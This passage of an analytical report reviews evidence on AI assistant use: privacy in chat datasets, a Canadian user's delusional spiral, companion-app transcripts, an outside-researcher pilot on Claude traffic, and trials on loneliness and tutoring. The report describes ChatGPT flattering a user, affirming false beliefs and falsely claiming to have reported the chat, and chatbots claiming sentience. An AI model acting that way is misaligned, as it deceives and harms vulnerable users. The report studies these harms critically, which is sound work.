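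The 70% figure depends heavily on the detector, and estimates of the share of text with personal information range from under 1% to over 70%. An automatic tool can't easily distinguish a user's own name from that of a football player or a character in a story. When publishers delete personal details, they leave placeholders behind. In the English conversations that Suh and Chang sampled, these placeholders appeared in 0.8% of WildChat conversations, while placeholders for names appeared in 28% of LMSYS conversations. LMSYS users are unlikely to have shared personal details 35 times as often; the dataset's publishers used a stricter tool.

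The 15% figure is more relevant to the prediction because it concerns things people often keep quiet about, though some of the explicit sexual content it includes must be fiction. *Trust No Bot* also found personal information in around half of translation requests, which the researchers hadn't expected. Someone who pastes in a letter or contract for translation may reveal more about the sender than about themselves. The original warnings concerned users who confide in an assistant and barely covered the people whose emails those users paste into it.

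WildChat's users had agreed to publication, yet many typed in private details. They may have trusted the promise of anonymity, or forgotten after the first few messages that their conversations would be published. Users of ordinary assistants could well disclose more, because they expect nobody to read their conversations and because the people who care most about privacy would have avoided WildChat.

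In the summer of 2025, some users learned that this expectation could be wrong. OECD's *OpenAI Removes ChatGPT Sharing Feature After Private Conversations Indexed by Google* (2025) reports that search engines had indexed ChatGPT conversations that people had shared by link. OpenAI withdrew the sharing feature after a public outcry. A few weeks later, more than 370,000 Grok conversations appeared in search results because of a similar design, according to OECD's *Grok Chatbot Leaks Hundreds of Thousands of User Conversations via Search Engines* (2025). Some contained sensitive personal data. The leak probably helps explain why Grok makes up so much of sharetrawl.

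These incidents also complicate the claim that open collections contain only conversations whose users gave consent, which is how Guo describes all seven of the Observatory's sources. A person who creates a link to show a friend a conversation has agreed to share it, but probably not to have it included in a research database.

The logs support the prediction that people give assistants private information, and the leaks show one way this can hurt them. Neither the logs nor the leaks can show whether people tell an assistant things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. People might have typed many of the same details into a search engine or an email, and they would have told some of them to a doctor.

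### Transcripts of delusional episodes

Large open collections contain mostly short conversations, so they are of little use for studying harm that develops over weeks. Researchers studying such harm need complete transcripts from people who know that something went wrong.

The best-known transcript belongs to Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter. Over three weeks in May 2025, Brooks came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting much of the internet. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether this was real, and it reassured him each time. He began to recover after he described the discovery to Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly false. By then his exchange with ChatGPT ran to about a million words.

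Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcript and published an analysis in October 2025. He ran about 200 of ChatGPT's messages through classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already released. The classifiers flagged more than 85% of the messages for unwavering agreement with the user and more than 90% for affirming that the user was special. Late in the exchange, ChatGPT told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review, although it had no way to do so.

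A full transcript shows the order of events, which a company's summary of a cluster usually leaves out. Brooks started with an ordinary question about mathematics, not a fixed delusion. He voiced doubts along the way and became more certain as ChatGPT dismissed them. Sharma and colleagues described the same kind of escalation in Claude conversations, but had to rely on summaries written by a model. The transcript also weakens one defence of OpenAI, that a user could have escaped simply by asking whether ChatGPT's claims were true.

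It is harder to say how unusual ChatGPT's behaviour was. The 85% rate for unwavering agreement may not be unusual, because an assistant helping someone plan a garden might also agree with nearly everything. Running the same classifiers on long, harmless conversations with the same version of ChatGPT would give Adler's figures a baseline.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* draws on logs from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many of these people came from a support group, and others had already appeared in the press. The logs contain 391,562 messages, or more than 20,000 per person. If users wrote about half of the messages, each sent about 10,000 on average. The average ChatGPT user of mid-2025, who sent 26 messages a week, would need over seven years to send that many.

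The researchers labelled each message using a list of 28 codes. About 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in about 21% of its messages. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. These statements may keep people talking, or people who talk for long enough may eventually get a chatbot to make them. Either way, a safety test that stops after a few exchanges would probably miss the behaviour.

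None of this shows how common delusional episodes are, because the researchers chose these 19 people for having come to harm. On a service with a billion users, researchers could find 19 such people whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in 50 million. Adding more harmed users would make the account of the mechanism more reliable but would not help estimate prevalence. That requires samples that were not selected by outcome, such as the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues graded.

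The transcripts also lack a comparison group, so they cannot show whether flattery caused the harm. Flattery could appear in every harmful conversation and be just as common in conversations that end well. Researchers could test this by collecting equally long transcripts from people who used the same models and came to no harm, then labeling both sets without knowing which was which. If the two groups received similar amounts of flattery, something else would have to explain the harm, perhaps events in the users' lives or lack of sleep.

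### Donated conversations from companion apps

Companion app makers publish even less about their users than assistant makers do, so donated transcripts are one of the few ways to see how these products respond to people in distress. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) collected 553 transcripts from Replika and Character.AI users and kept 145. It examines when a chatbot goes along with a vulnerable user and when it resists, and includes OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4.1 for comparison.

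When the systems resisted, GPT-4.1 mostly referred people to outside help, whereas Replika and Character.AI mostly disagreed with what the user had said. Of the 221 Character.AI replies that resisted, 64% were substantive disagreement and few were referrals. A safety score that counted every kind of resistance as equally good would hide this difference. A companion that argues with a lonely user may be giving sensible advice, but the user is still talking to the companion, while a referral at least points them towards someone else.

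Role-play makes these transcripts hard to label. Many of the unclear cases came from Character.AI, where a refusal may be part of playing a difficult character. When the researchers labeled 48 items without seeing the model's labels, they agreed with the model on 87.5% of them.

The donors also chose to take part, as the researchers acknowledge. People who are ashamed of an intense relationship with a chatbot may never donate their transcripts, while people who are proud of one, or angry with the company, have a reason to. The 145 transcripts can't show which group is larger. They do show that a companion app can resist differently from a general-purpose model, so results from ChatGPT or Claude may not carry over to companion app users.

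## Outside researchers working on company data

Public collections overrepresent unusual users, while studies of company logs mostly answer the company's own questions. In spring 2026, Anthropic tried to avoid both problems by letting three outside groups use Claude's traffic to study their own questions, without seeing any of the conversations. The groups were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities and risks of advanced AI models.

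### How the pilot worked

Each group chose what to study and wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation. Anthropic's staff helped with the wording, and its lawyers and privacy team checked the final version. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat. Anthropic then ran and paid for the analysis of about 250,000 conversations per group from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai chats, while METR studied Claude Code sessions. The researchers received only cluster descriptions and tallies.

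The contracts limited Anthropic's review to four matters: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The groups could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. Accuracy is the most open to interpretation, because a company could present a disagreement about a conclusion as a factual correction. Anthropic reports that the corrections it requested concerned descriptions of its tool's methodology.

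Before handing over the results, Anthropic's staff read every cluster and edited or removed some. The affected clusters contained 4.28% of conversations in Stanford's study, 3.85% in Oxford's and 2.96% in METR's. Anthropic says it shared most of the clusters about misuse and withheld only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, but Stanford's paper says the conversations removed were those that broke the usage policies. If Anthropic's more detailed account is right, the data still include most misuse but lack some cases where safeguards failed.

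Anthropic also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading clusters. That was probably better than releasing them, but Anthropic made the decision, and Oxford couldn't check the suspicion against the conversations.

### How often people bring consequential work to Claude

The Stanford paper, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, covers 249,834 conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. Claude rated the stakes of the task in each conversation on a four-level scale, based on how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it, and how much damage a mistake could do. It marked a conversation "not applicable" if there was no task with clear stakes.

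| Level | Example in Claude's instructions | Share of graded conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% |
| Operational | A draft presentation for one's own team | 24% |
| Consequential | A client email that needs careful wording | 44% |
| High stakes | A regulatory filing | 12% |

The top two levels add up to 56% of the conversations that Claude graded. But 34% of all conversations had no task to grade, so the top two levels make up only about 37% of the total. Anthropic's summary omits this qualification when it says that over half of Claude conversations involved delegating consequential tasks. A separate yes-or-no question supports the lower figure, since it identified high-stakes tasks in 7.8% of all conversations, or about 12% of the 66% that Claude graded.

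The bar for "consequential" is also fairly low, since a careful client email meets it and many office workers write one every day. But the instructions exclude questions and answers that produce no document or other output, so someone who asks whether chest pain needs an ambulance might not count. Legal and financial guidance had the highest average stakes, with about 24% of its graded conversations rated high stakes, while personal health and lifestyle guidance ranked near the bottom.

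"Delegated" overstates what the data show, because Claude graded the task under discussion rather than the part the user handed over. For example, a lawyer who asks for a clearer synonym while drafting a contract could count as having brought high-stakes work to Claude.

The Stanford researchers contrast their result with earlier evidence that people prefer to use AI for tasks with little accountability and trust algorithms less when more is at stake. They cite a study of writers who use AI and an experiment with hypothetical scenarios, neither of which measured what share of an assistant's traffic is consequential.

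People who prefer to give an assistant trivial tasks could still bring it mostly consequential ones. Suppose someone has 80 consequential tasks and 20 trivial ones, and brings Claude 20 of the consequential tasks and 15 of the trivial ones. Consequential tasks then make up 57% of the person's conversations with Claude, even though the person brought it 75% of the trivial tasks and only 25% of the consequential ones. To learn what people prefer, researchers would also need data on the tasks people kept for themselves.

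The study does refute the stronger claim that people never use assistants for consequential work. It also gives some evidence that people are more careful when more is at stake. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and people used Claude's output unchanged in 21% of the ephemeral conversations and 13% of the high-stakes ones.

The most serious tasks only partly fit this pattern. People substantially reworked Claude's output in 60% of conversations about consequential tasks but in 52% of those about high-stakes tasks, where they more often asked for explanations instead. The paper interprets this in one place as closer scrutiny and in another as a possible weakening of human oversight. The logs fit both interpretations, because someone who has had a contract explained may then rewrite it elsewhere or simply sign it.

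### Who leads and who learns

Claude labelled 72% of conversations "human leads, AI assists", which its instructions defined as cases where the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". That definition has little to do with who makes the decisions, so the figure offers little reassurance to anyone worried about lost judgement.

A person who describes their symptoms and then does exactly what Claude recommends would fit that definition, because Claude needed the description. This may be why only 4.9% of conversations seeking personal medical guidance fell into the two categories in which the AI works mostly alone, compared with 58.7% of those about presentation slides. Sharma and colleagues found users asking Claude for ready-made messages to a partner, and these users could also count as leading. The 72% figure is therefore weak evidence against the prediction that people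 would hand over their judgement.

The study provides more evidence on the prediction about tutoring. Claude taught something in 67% of the 175,000 conversations in which the user seemed to want to learn, or about 47% of all conversations. Only 15% of the teaching conversations were about academic work, so people often seek explanations outside formal study. The researchers measured whether Claude explained things, but not whether users understood or remembered the explanations.

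The researchers also compared 19 countries using an index of how ready governments are to use AI. Claude taught users at similar rates across these countries, but users in countries with higher scores more often tried to understand its output (a correlation of 0.54) and less often used it unchanged (−0.46). These correlations are only suggestive because they cover just 19 countries and Claude's users are unlikely to be typical of any of them.

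About half of all conversations contained friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. Invented information was the main source of friction in 8.3% of these conversations, or about 4% of all conversations. Users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of conversations with friction, and when they challenged Claude's reasoning, Claude judged the outcome productive 81.5% of the time. People therefore often notice problems and push back, but these figures don't measure how often they miss them, because an invented fact that neither the user nor the grader noticed would not be counted as friction. The breakdowns by source and response are rough because they rely on cluster sizes.

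### Early results from Oxford and METR

In early December 2026, Anthropic still listed the write-ups from Oxford and METR as unfinished. METR's *Updates*, a list of publications through 5 November, doesn't include a write-up. The only published results are Anthropic's short summaries, which give no numbers.

Researchers at Oxford are studying how people feel while they use Claude. When Claude was warm, people tended to be more positive. When it refused or disagreed, they tended to push back, and when it was eccentric, they became more intellectually engaged. It is unclear which side influenced the other, since a cheerful user may well get a warmer reply. Claude also labeled both sides of each conversation, so an overall impression that the exchange was pleasant could influence both labels.

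The Oxford group also found that absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related to one another in much the same way as in a separate study of everyday web browsing. This suggests that using an assistant is not an entirely new kind of emotional experience. But the comparison doesn't cover how strong the feelings were, so one activity could still be far more frustrating than the other.

METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. Claude guesses how long a task would have taken without AI, and METR compares that guess with the time people spent on the task using different Claude models. Anthropic chose a period that included a model release so that METR could compare use before and after. The preliminary finding is that newer models save significantly more time.

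METR checked Claude's guesses against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. The guesses could still all be too high, as could Anthropic's own time estimates. That would matter less when comparing two models, because it would affect both equally. But the comparison could be wrong if people gave the newer model different work, or if the newer model wrote more elaborate code that Claude assumed would take a person longer.

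A smaller trial of a similar method shows how large these problems can be. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff, using a definition of time savings from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). The seven people appeared to finish the tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI. The grading model's guesses were typically within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates METR compared them with, and mostly too high.

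The trial reports its results as a soft upper limit on the true gain, partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. For one employee, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time the tasks would have taken without AI. AI also doesn't speed up everything people do in a day. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times rather than four.

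*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (November 2026) used five model upgrades in Claude Code and a 19-day suspension of the model Fable 5 to test whether access to better models increased output. It found no increase. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's early result, since a model can save time on each task without increasing total work, for example if people spend the saved time on something else. But it is a good reason not to treat estimated time savings as extra output.

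### How independent the studies were

Anthropic chose groups that had expertise it lacked and that it already knew and trusted to cope with a rough pilot. These ties didn't necessarily make them reluctant to criticise the company. In May 2026, METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). However, METR receives model access and usage credits from Anthropic and several of its competitors.

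Anthropic's choice of partners probably affects which questions are studied more than what the studies find. None of the three projects was designed to measure emotional dependence, fraud or the disclosure of secrets, and a group that wants to study those has to persuade Anthropic to run its questions. METR's project overlapped with the company's own study of coding agents. Anthropic put the two teams in touch and says both studies improved as a result, but the contact also makes any agreement between their findings less independent.

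A more serious weakness is that nobody could check the labels on Claude's traffic. Anthropic's researchers normally refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside researchers couldn't because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They had to refine their questions on WildChat instead, so some didn't work properly on Claude's traffic.

Stanford's check was also very small. The researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations for each question, and Claude agreed with them 56% of the time. They then rewrote the questions until Claude got every label right on the same sample. Even if Claude had labelled ten new conversations perfectly, its error rate could still be as high as about 26%. A later run on 10,000 WildChat conversations tested whether the answers were spread across the categories, not whether they were correct.

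At least one result looks suspiciously high. Claude labeled 6.8% of conversations as involving discussion of how AI or other technology affects jobs, careers or the future of work, but that figure may include ordinary requests for career advice. Anthropic could test such labels on conversations that users have agreed to share, as it did in 2025 for its study of emotional support.

The samples also exclude Team, Enterprise and API customers. This is a large gap for research on work, because many people presumably use Claude for their jobs through an employer's account. METR's sample was even narrower because it included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

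Each study drew a separate sample, and Anthropic hasn't yet supported research that follows users over time. Outside researchers therefore can't use the pilot's data to test whether people become more dependent on Claude or lose skills.

### The privacy audit

Anthropic had researchers at Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab test the privacy of the clusters it planned to publish, but it hired no outsiders to read raw conversations. It gave the researchers two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. They tried to link a person to their use of Claude, to learn something sensitive about a person or a small group, or to expose an organisation's private plans.

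The auditors identified no users and found no violation of the privacy standard that Anthropic wrote for the test. However, they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description kept some of the project's distinctive wording. The audit is good evidence that the published clusters are hard to trace to individuals. It didn't cover the security of the raw conversations or how Anthropic handles them internally.

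Anthropic plans to respond by substantially raising the minimum number of users in a cluster. This would protect privacy, but it would also remove more of the small clusters, where rare harms are most likely to appear, so future outside studies may be less useful for testing predictions about unusual behaviour. Fixed-choice questions would be less affected because they don't need a separate cluster for each kind of harm.

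### Other ways to get access

Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. The MIT Media Lab had worked on ChatGPT records in 2025, but in a joint study with OpenAI. Companies have also let outsiders examine their safety systems. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. That kind of access can reveal weaknesses in a company's safeguards, but not how the public uses ChatGPT.

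All these arrangements depend on a company's consent. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive, and hasn't decided how far to expand it. Researchers might also get data through the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society. The Act would cover an AI assistant only if the European Commission designates the service.

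Researchers can also ask users directly for their data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2026) studied how people's use changes, using 825,000 ChatGPT interactions donated by 300 users. That is far fewer people than in the pilot, and all of them volunteered. But they donated an average of 2,750 interactions each, so researchers can follow the same person over time, and no company had to approve the research questions.

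## Experiments and surveys: what conversation records cannot show

Suppose a company finds that people who talk to its assistant for two hours a day are lonelier than people who use it for ten minutes. The assistant may have made the heavy users lonely by taking up evenings they would otherwise have spent with friends. They may have been lonely already and turned to the assistant for company. Or a third factor, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, may have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use. The conversation records could look the same in all three cases. Following the same people for longer helps only a little, because their lives can change in the same month that their use does.

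Anthropic admits to a similar gap. When describing the tool it now uses to interview people, it writes that its earlier research was much better at showing what people do with Claude than how the answers affect them.

An experiment can separate these explanations by randomly assigning who uses what. If researchers toss a coin for each of 1,000 volunteers, the two groups will contain similar numbers of introverts, night-shift workers and recently divorced people, even if nobody asked about these traits. If one group is later lonelier by more than chance would normally produce, the assignment is the likely cause. This applies only to what was randomly assigned. If the volunteers also choose how long to chat, comparing heavy and light users is no better than the company's original comparison.

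### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The team that studied heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode also ran a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral, professional voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice.

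The researchers also assigned each person one of three tasks. Some people got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The rest talked about whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being separated from it), and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences. In all, 981 people finished the trial, and they held 31,857 conversations. The main findings rest on very different kinds of comparison:

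| Finding | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| People given a voice chatted for longer: 5.6 minutes a day (neutral) or 6.2 (engaging), compared with 4.4 for text | Random assignment |
| For the same time spent, people given a voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people given text | Random assignment, adjusted for time that people chose |
| For the same time spent, people given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who picked their own | Random assignment, adjusted for time that people chose |
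| People who chatted for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people | People's own choices |
| Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks | No comparison, because everyone used a chatbot |

Only the first finding comes purely from random assignment. Adjusting for time spent can bias the comparison, because the assignment itself changed how long people chatted. Six minutes a day was about average for people given the engaging voice, but more than most text users spent. Comparing two people who each spent six minutes therefore compares an ordinary voice user with an unusually keen text user, and they may differ in ways the questionnaires didn't capture. The differences were also small, between 0.03 and 0.11 on scales that span three or four points.

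The link between heavy use and loneliness is the finding most relevant to the prediction of emotional dependence, but random assignment does not support it. Phang and colleagues, who analysed the same trial, found a correlation of −0.22 between time spent and the change in social contact, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. They also found some evidence of causation in the opposite direction. People with less social contact at the start used the chatbot slightly more, and people who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations with it.

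In the study by Phang and colleagues, people with little social contact used the chatbot more, and people who used it more lost contact. Yet people who started with little contact fared slightly better on average than the others, probably because of regression to the mean. Someone who fills in a questionnaire during an unusually solitary week will probably look more sociable a month later, however much they use a chatbot. A company that followed only its loneliest users could easily mistake this change for a benefit of its product.

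The trial also provides little evidence about extreme use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. About 61% of the 2,539 people recruited didn't finish, and those who stayed for a month of daily tasks may not be typical.

Among people who used the chatbot for longer, impersonal conversations were more strongly linked to emotional dependence than conversations on topics people chose freely, which doesn't fit the usual picture of dependence. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and problem-solving without looking to it for comfort. People again chose how long to chat, so the link may not be causal, but it raises the possibility that practical use has social effects too.

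### Two weeks without an assistant

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility by taking assistants away from people who already used them. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 people to go without assistants for 14 days and 319 to go without them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI assistant web addresses and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from any other device.

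Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). A drop of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. If giving up AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

People in the 14-day group also met more people in person and felt more supported by others. They didn't spend less time working, and their mood and general well-being didn't measurably improve.

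Two weeks after everyone went back to using AI, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.02). This doesn't necessarily mean the effect grew, because the first figure is an average over the two weeks, while the second comes from a single later survey with fewer people and a different calculation.

These participants mainly used ChatGPT for productivity (the most frequent use for 84.4% of them) rather than companionship, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think that assistants displace small exchanges with other people, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. When they asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers explicitly mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI. Another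 42.3% described little or no change, so if displacement is the explanation, many people either didn't experience it or didn't notice it.

### A harm with no emotional conversation in it

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken instead of phoning their mother. The conversation record includes the question and a good answer, but nothing about the phone call they would otherwise have made.

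None of the company studies described earlier could have found this, since they searched for emotional language or excluded plainly factual conversations. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because the harm doesn't appear in the text and can only be found by comparing users with people who don't have the assistant.

A small effect on many people could also outweigh a severe one on a few. If the loneliest 10% of users count as very lonely, and everyone's loneliness score fell by 0.10 standard deviations, about 8.4% would still be above the old threshold (assuming scores follow a bell curve), a drop of 1.6 percentage points. That is roughly ten times the 0.15% of weekly users who showed heightened attachment in OpenAI's estimate. The comparison is crude, since being slightly above a threshold is not as bad as neglecting one's family for a chatbot, and the participants used ChatGPT more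 than most people do. But it shows why a low rate of emotional conversations is not enough to tell whether assistants make people lonelier.

### How reliable the loneliness result is

The experiment was designed to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations but found one of about 0.1. Repeated surveys of the same people made the estimate more precise, but the p-value still implies a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be negligible. Studies that barely reach statistical significance also tend to overestimate effects, because they are more likely to reach it when chance has inflated the result.

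Blinding was impossible because participants knew whether they had to give up ChatGPT. Those who went without it for two weeks may have wanted to believe the effort was worthwhile, and may have answered questions about loneliness accordingly. The 14-day group could also earn an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. However, if participants had simply been giving cheerful answers, their reported mood and well-being should also have risen, and neither did. Wishful thinking is also less likely to distort a count of the people someone met that day than a report of a feeling, although the count was self-reported too.

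Dropout is a harder problem because it differed between the groups. The final survey reached 86% of the 14-day group but only 74% of the one-day group, probably because the 14-day group had more money at stake. If sociable, busy people were especially likely to leave the one-day group, those who remained would be lonelier on average, and giving up AI would seem to help even if it did nothing. If lonely people left instead, the study would understate the benefit. Zhao and colleagues report that an analysis reweighted for dropout gave similar estimates, but reweighting can correct only for differences the researchers recorded.

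At the follow-up, people in the 14-day group reported using AI considerably less than the one-day group did. Yet among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. The lasting drop in loneliness may come from new habits, such as asking colleagues for help, that people can keep up without using ChatGPT less. But if people overstated how much they had cut down, they may also have overstated how much better they felt.

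The two trials' results are also less consistent than their headlines suggest. If time spent with an assistant caused loneliness, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping, but in the deactivation experiment the size of the effect did not depend on daily use. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer did benefit more. This may mean that established habits matter more than hours of use per day, although early adopters could differ in many other ways.

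Some participants attributed their better social lives to more free time or fewer distractions, so it isn't clear how much of the effect is specific to AI. A better test would add a third group that gives up another daily computer habit, such as reading news sites. For now, the experiment is the best evidence that ordinary use of assistants can make people slightly lonelier, but it is a single result that needs repeating.

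### Do AI tutors teach?

Usage data showed heavy demand for tutoring but not whether anyone learned. Trials that end with a test can measure learning, and those published in 2026 found gains ranging from clear to very small.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. A randomly chosen half of the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The feature mostly responds with guiding questions and seldom gives answers. Each pair of pupils shared a device, and teachers planned the lessons and led class discussions. An outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

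The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations in eight weeks, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.49. That would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. This conversion implies that pupils in those countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year, so even a moderate improvement converts to more than a year of progress.

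Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. Google estimates that a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average would gain about 0.45, and a pupil who started one standard deviation below it only about 0.06. This gives little support to the hope that AI would give every struggling child a tutor. The trial also can't separate the effect of Gemini from the effects of the devices, the pair work and the new lesson format, because the other classes carried on with standard lessons. Google, which has an interest in the result, openly acknowledges this and credits the teachers as much as the software.

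The pupils' conversations are encouraging. Google reports that pupils focused on getting direct answers in 5% of conversations. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, reports that questions seeking solutions fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last. An overall rate of 5% is hard to reconcile with weekly rates that fell from 25% to 10%, so the 5% probably counts conversations and the weekly rates count single questions.

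The Tennessee trial was longer and had much weaker results. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed pupils in 18 middle schools for two years. Within each school, randomly chosen grades were assigned to use Khan Academy, a website with maths exercises, together with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The pupils were below grade level and used it in the remedial sessions they already attended. Their scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, roughly the gain expected from Khan Academy without an AI tutor, based on earlier research.

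From the test scores alone, nobody could tell whether Khanmigo was a poor tutor or whether the pupils had ignored it. The usage records from the second year point strongly to the latter:

- 96% of pupils messaged Khanmigo at least once.
- The typical (median) pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised.
- The typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.
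- Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

A company could have published only the first of these figures and announced that nearly every pupil was using its AI tutor. The last three figures show why that use made so little difference. Khan Academy made the tutor open by default in January 2026, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils messaged it.

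LA School Report describes the same difficulty with another AI tutoring programme. Pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although the schools expected two 30-minute sessions. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo is ready for a keen pupil who wants a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way."

More use would not necessarily have produced more learning. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in which human tutors encouraged pupils to use a reading platform more. Use went up, but achievement didn't. They also cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in exams taken without it. A version restricted to tutoring avoided the harm. Usage records from the unrestricted group would have looked excellent because they would have shown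 busy students getting the right answers.

Activity counts, such as the number of completed exercises, can also understate the benefits of AI help. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports an experiment with more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district. Pupils with AI help progressed more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they were more accurate on the questions they reached.

A trial with university students had better results than the one in Tennessee. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compared control classes with classes that used AI tools designed by their instructors. Relative to earlier years, learning improved by 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes with AI (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). The researchers measured learning with assessments on which students couldn't use AI, typically supervised paper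 exams.

In Sierra Leone and at the universities, teachers decided how AI would fit into their classes, while in Tennessee it was mostly up to the pupils to ask the tutor for help. That may explain why the gains in Tennessee were so much smaller, although the trials differed in many other ways. Together, the trials support the prediction that people can learn from AI, at least in classes where a teacher has planned its use. Someone who just asks an assistant for answers may be more like the students with unrestricted access in the experiment by Bastani and colleagues. The amount of tutoring in a company's logs does not measure how much anyone learns.

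### What people hoped for, feared and experienced

Surveys can't establish causes the way trials can, but they cover experiences that no trial has tested. The largest is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. In one week of December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude then sorted their answers into categories.

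When asked what they most wanted from AI, 19% of respondents described doing better or more meaningful work, 14% wanted personal growth or better well-being, and 11% wanted more free time. Many people first talked about productivity but, when asked why, said they wanted to leave work on time or see more of their families. An analysis of usage logs would classify these people's requests as work.

Of the respondents, 81% said AI had at some point taken a step towards what they wanted. The most common benefit was productivity (32%), followed by having a partner to think with (17%) and learning (10%). Emotional support accounted for 6%.

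The three most common worries were unreliable answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%), and loss of human autonomy (22%). People could name several worries, and the same person often reported both a benefit and the matching fear. One lawyer in Israel used AI to save time on contracts and wondered whether this was weakening their ability to read them unaided. A user in South Korea confided in Claude while a friendship was strained, then lost the friend and regretted not talking to them. Zhao and colleagues describe the same displacement, but here the conversations were personal.

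These answers come from people who had Claude accounts and were willing to spend time talking to Claude about AI. People who had tried an assistant and given up on it would mostly be missing, so the 81% is probably higher than it would be among everyone who has tried one. Yes was also an easy answer to give, because the question was whether AI had "ever" taken a step towards a goal.

### People who call themselves dependent

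*Always Want to Use it for Everything* asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly what dependence on AI meant to them. About a quarter (74 people) agreed that they felt dependent, but their scores on the existing questionnaires for AI dependence did not indicate dependence.

The young adults' descriptions help explain the mismatch. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, participants associated dependence with constant use, wanting to save effort, and handing tasks over to chatbots. Some felt inadequate because they thought their abilities were fading. Emotional use was a minor part of their dependence. The typical self-described dependent user rated their use of chatbots to manage feelings at 2 on a five-point scale, compared with 1 for everyone else.

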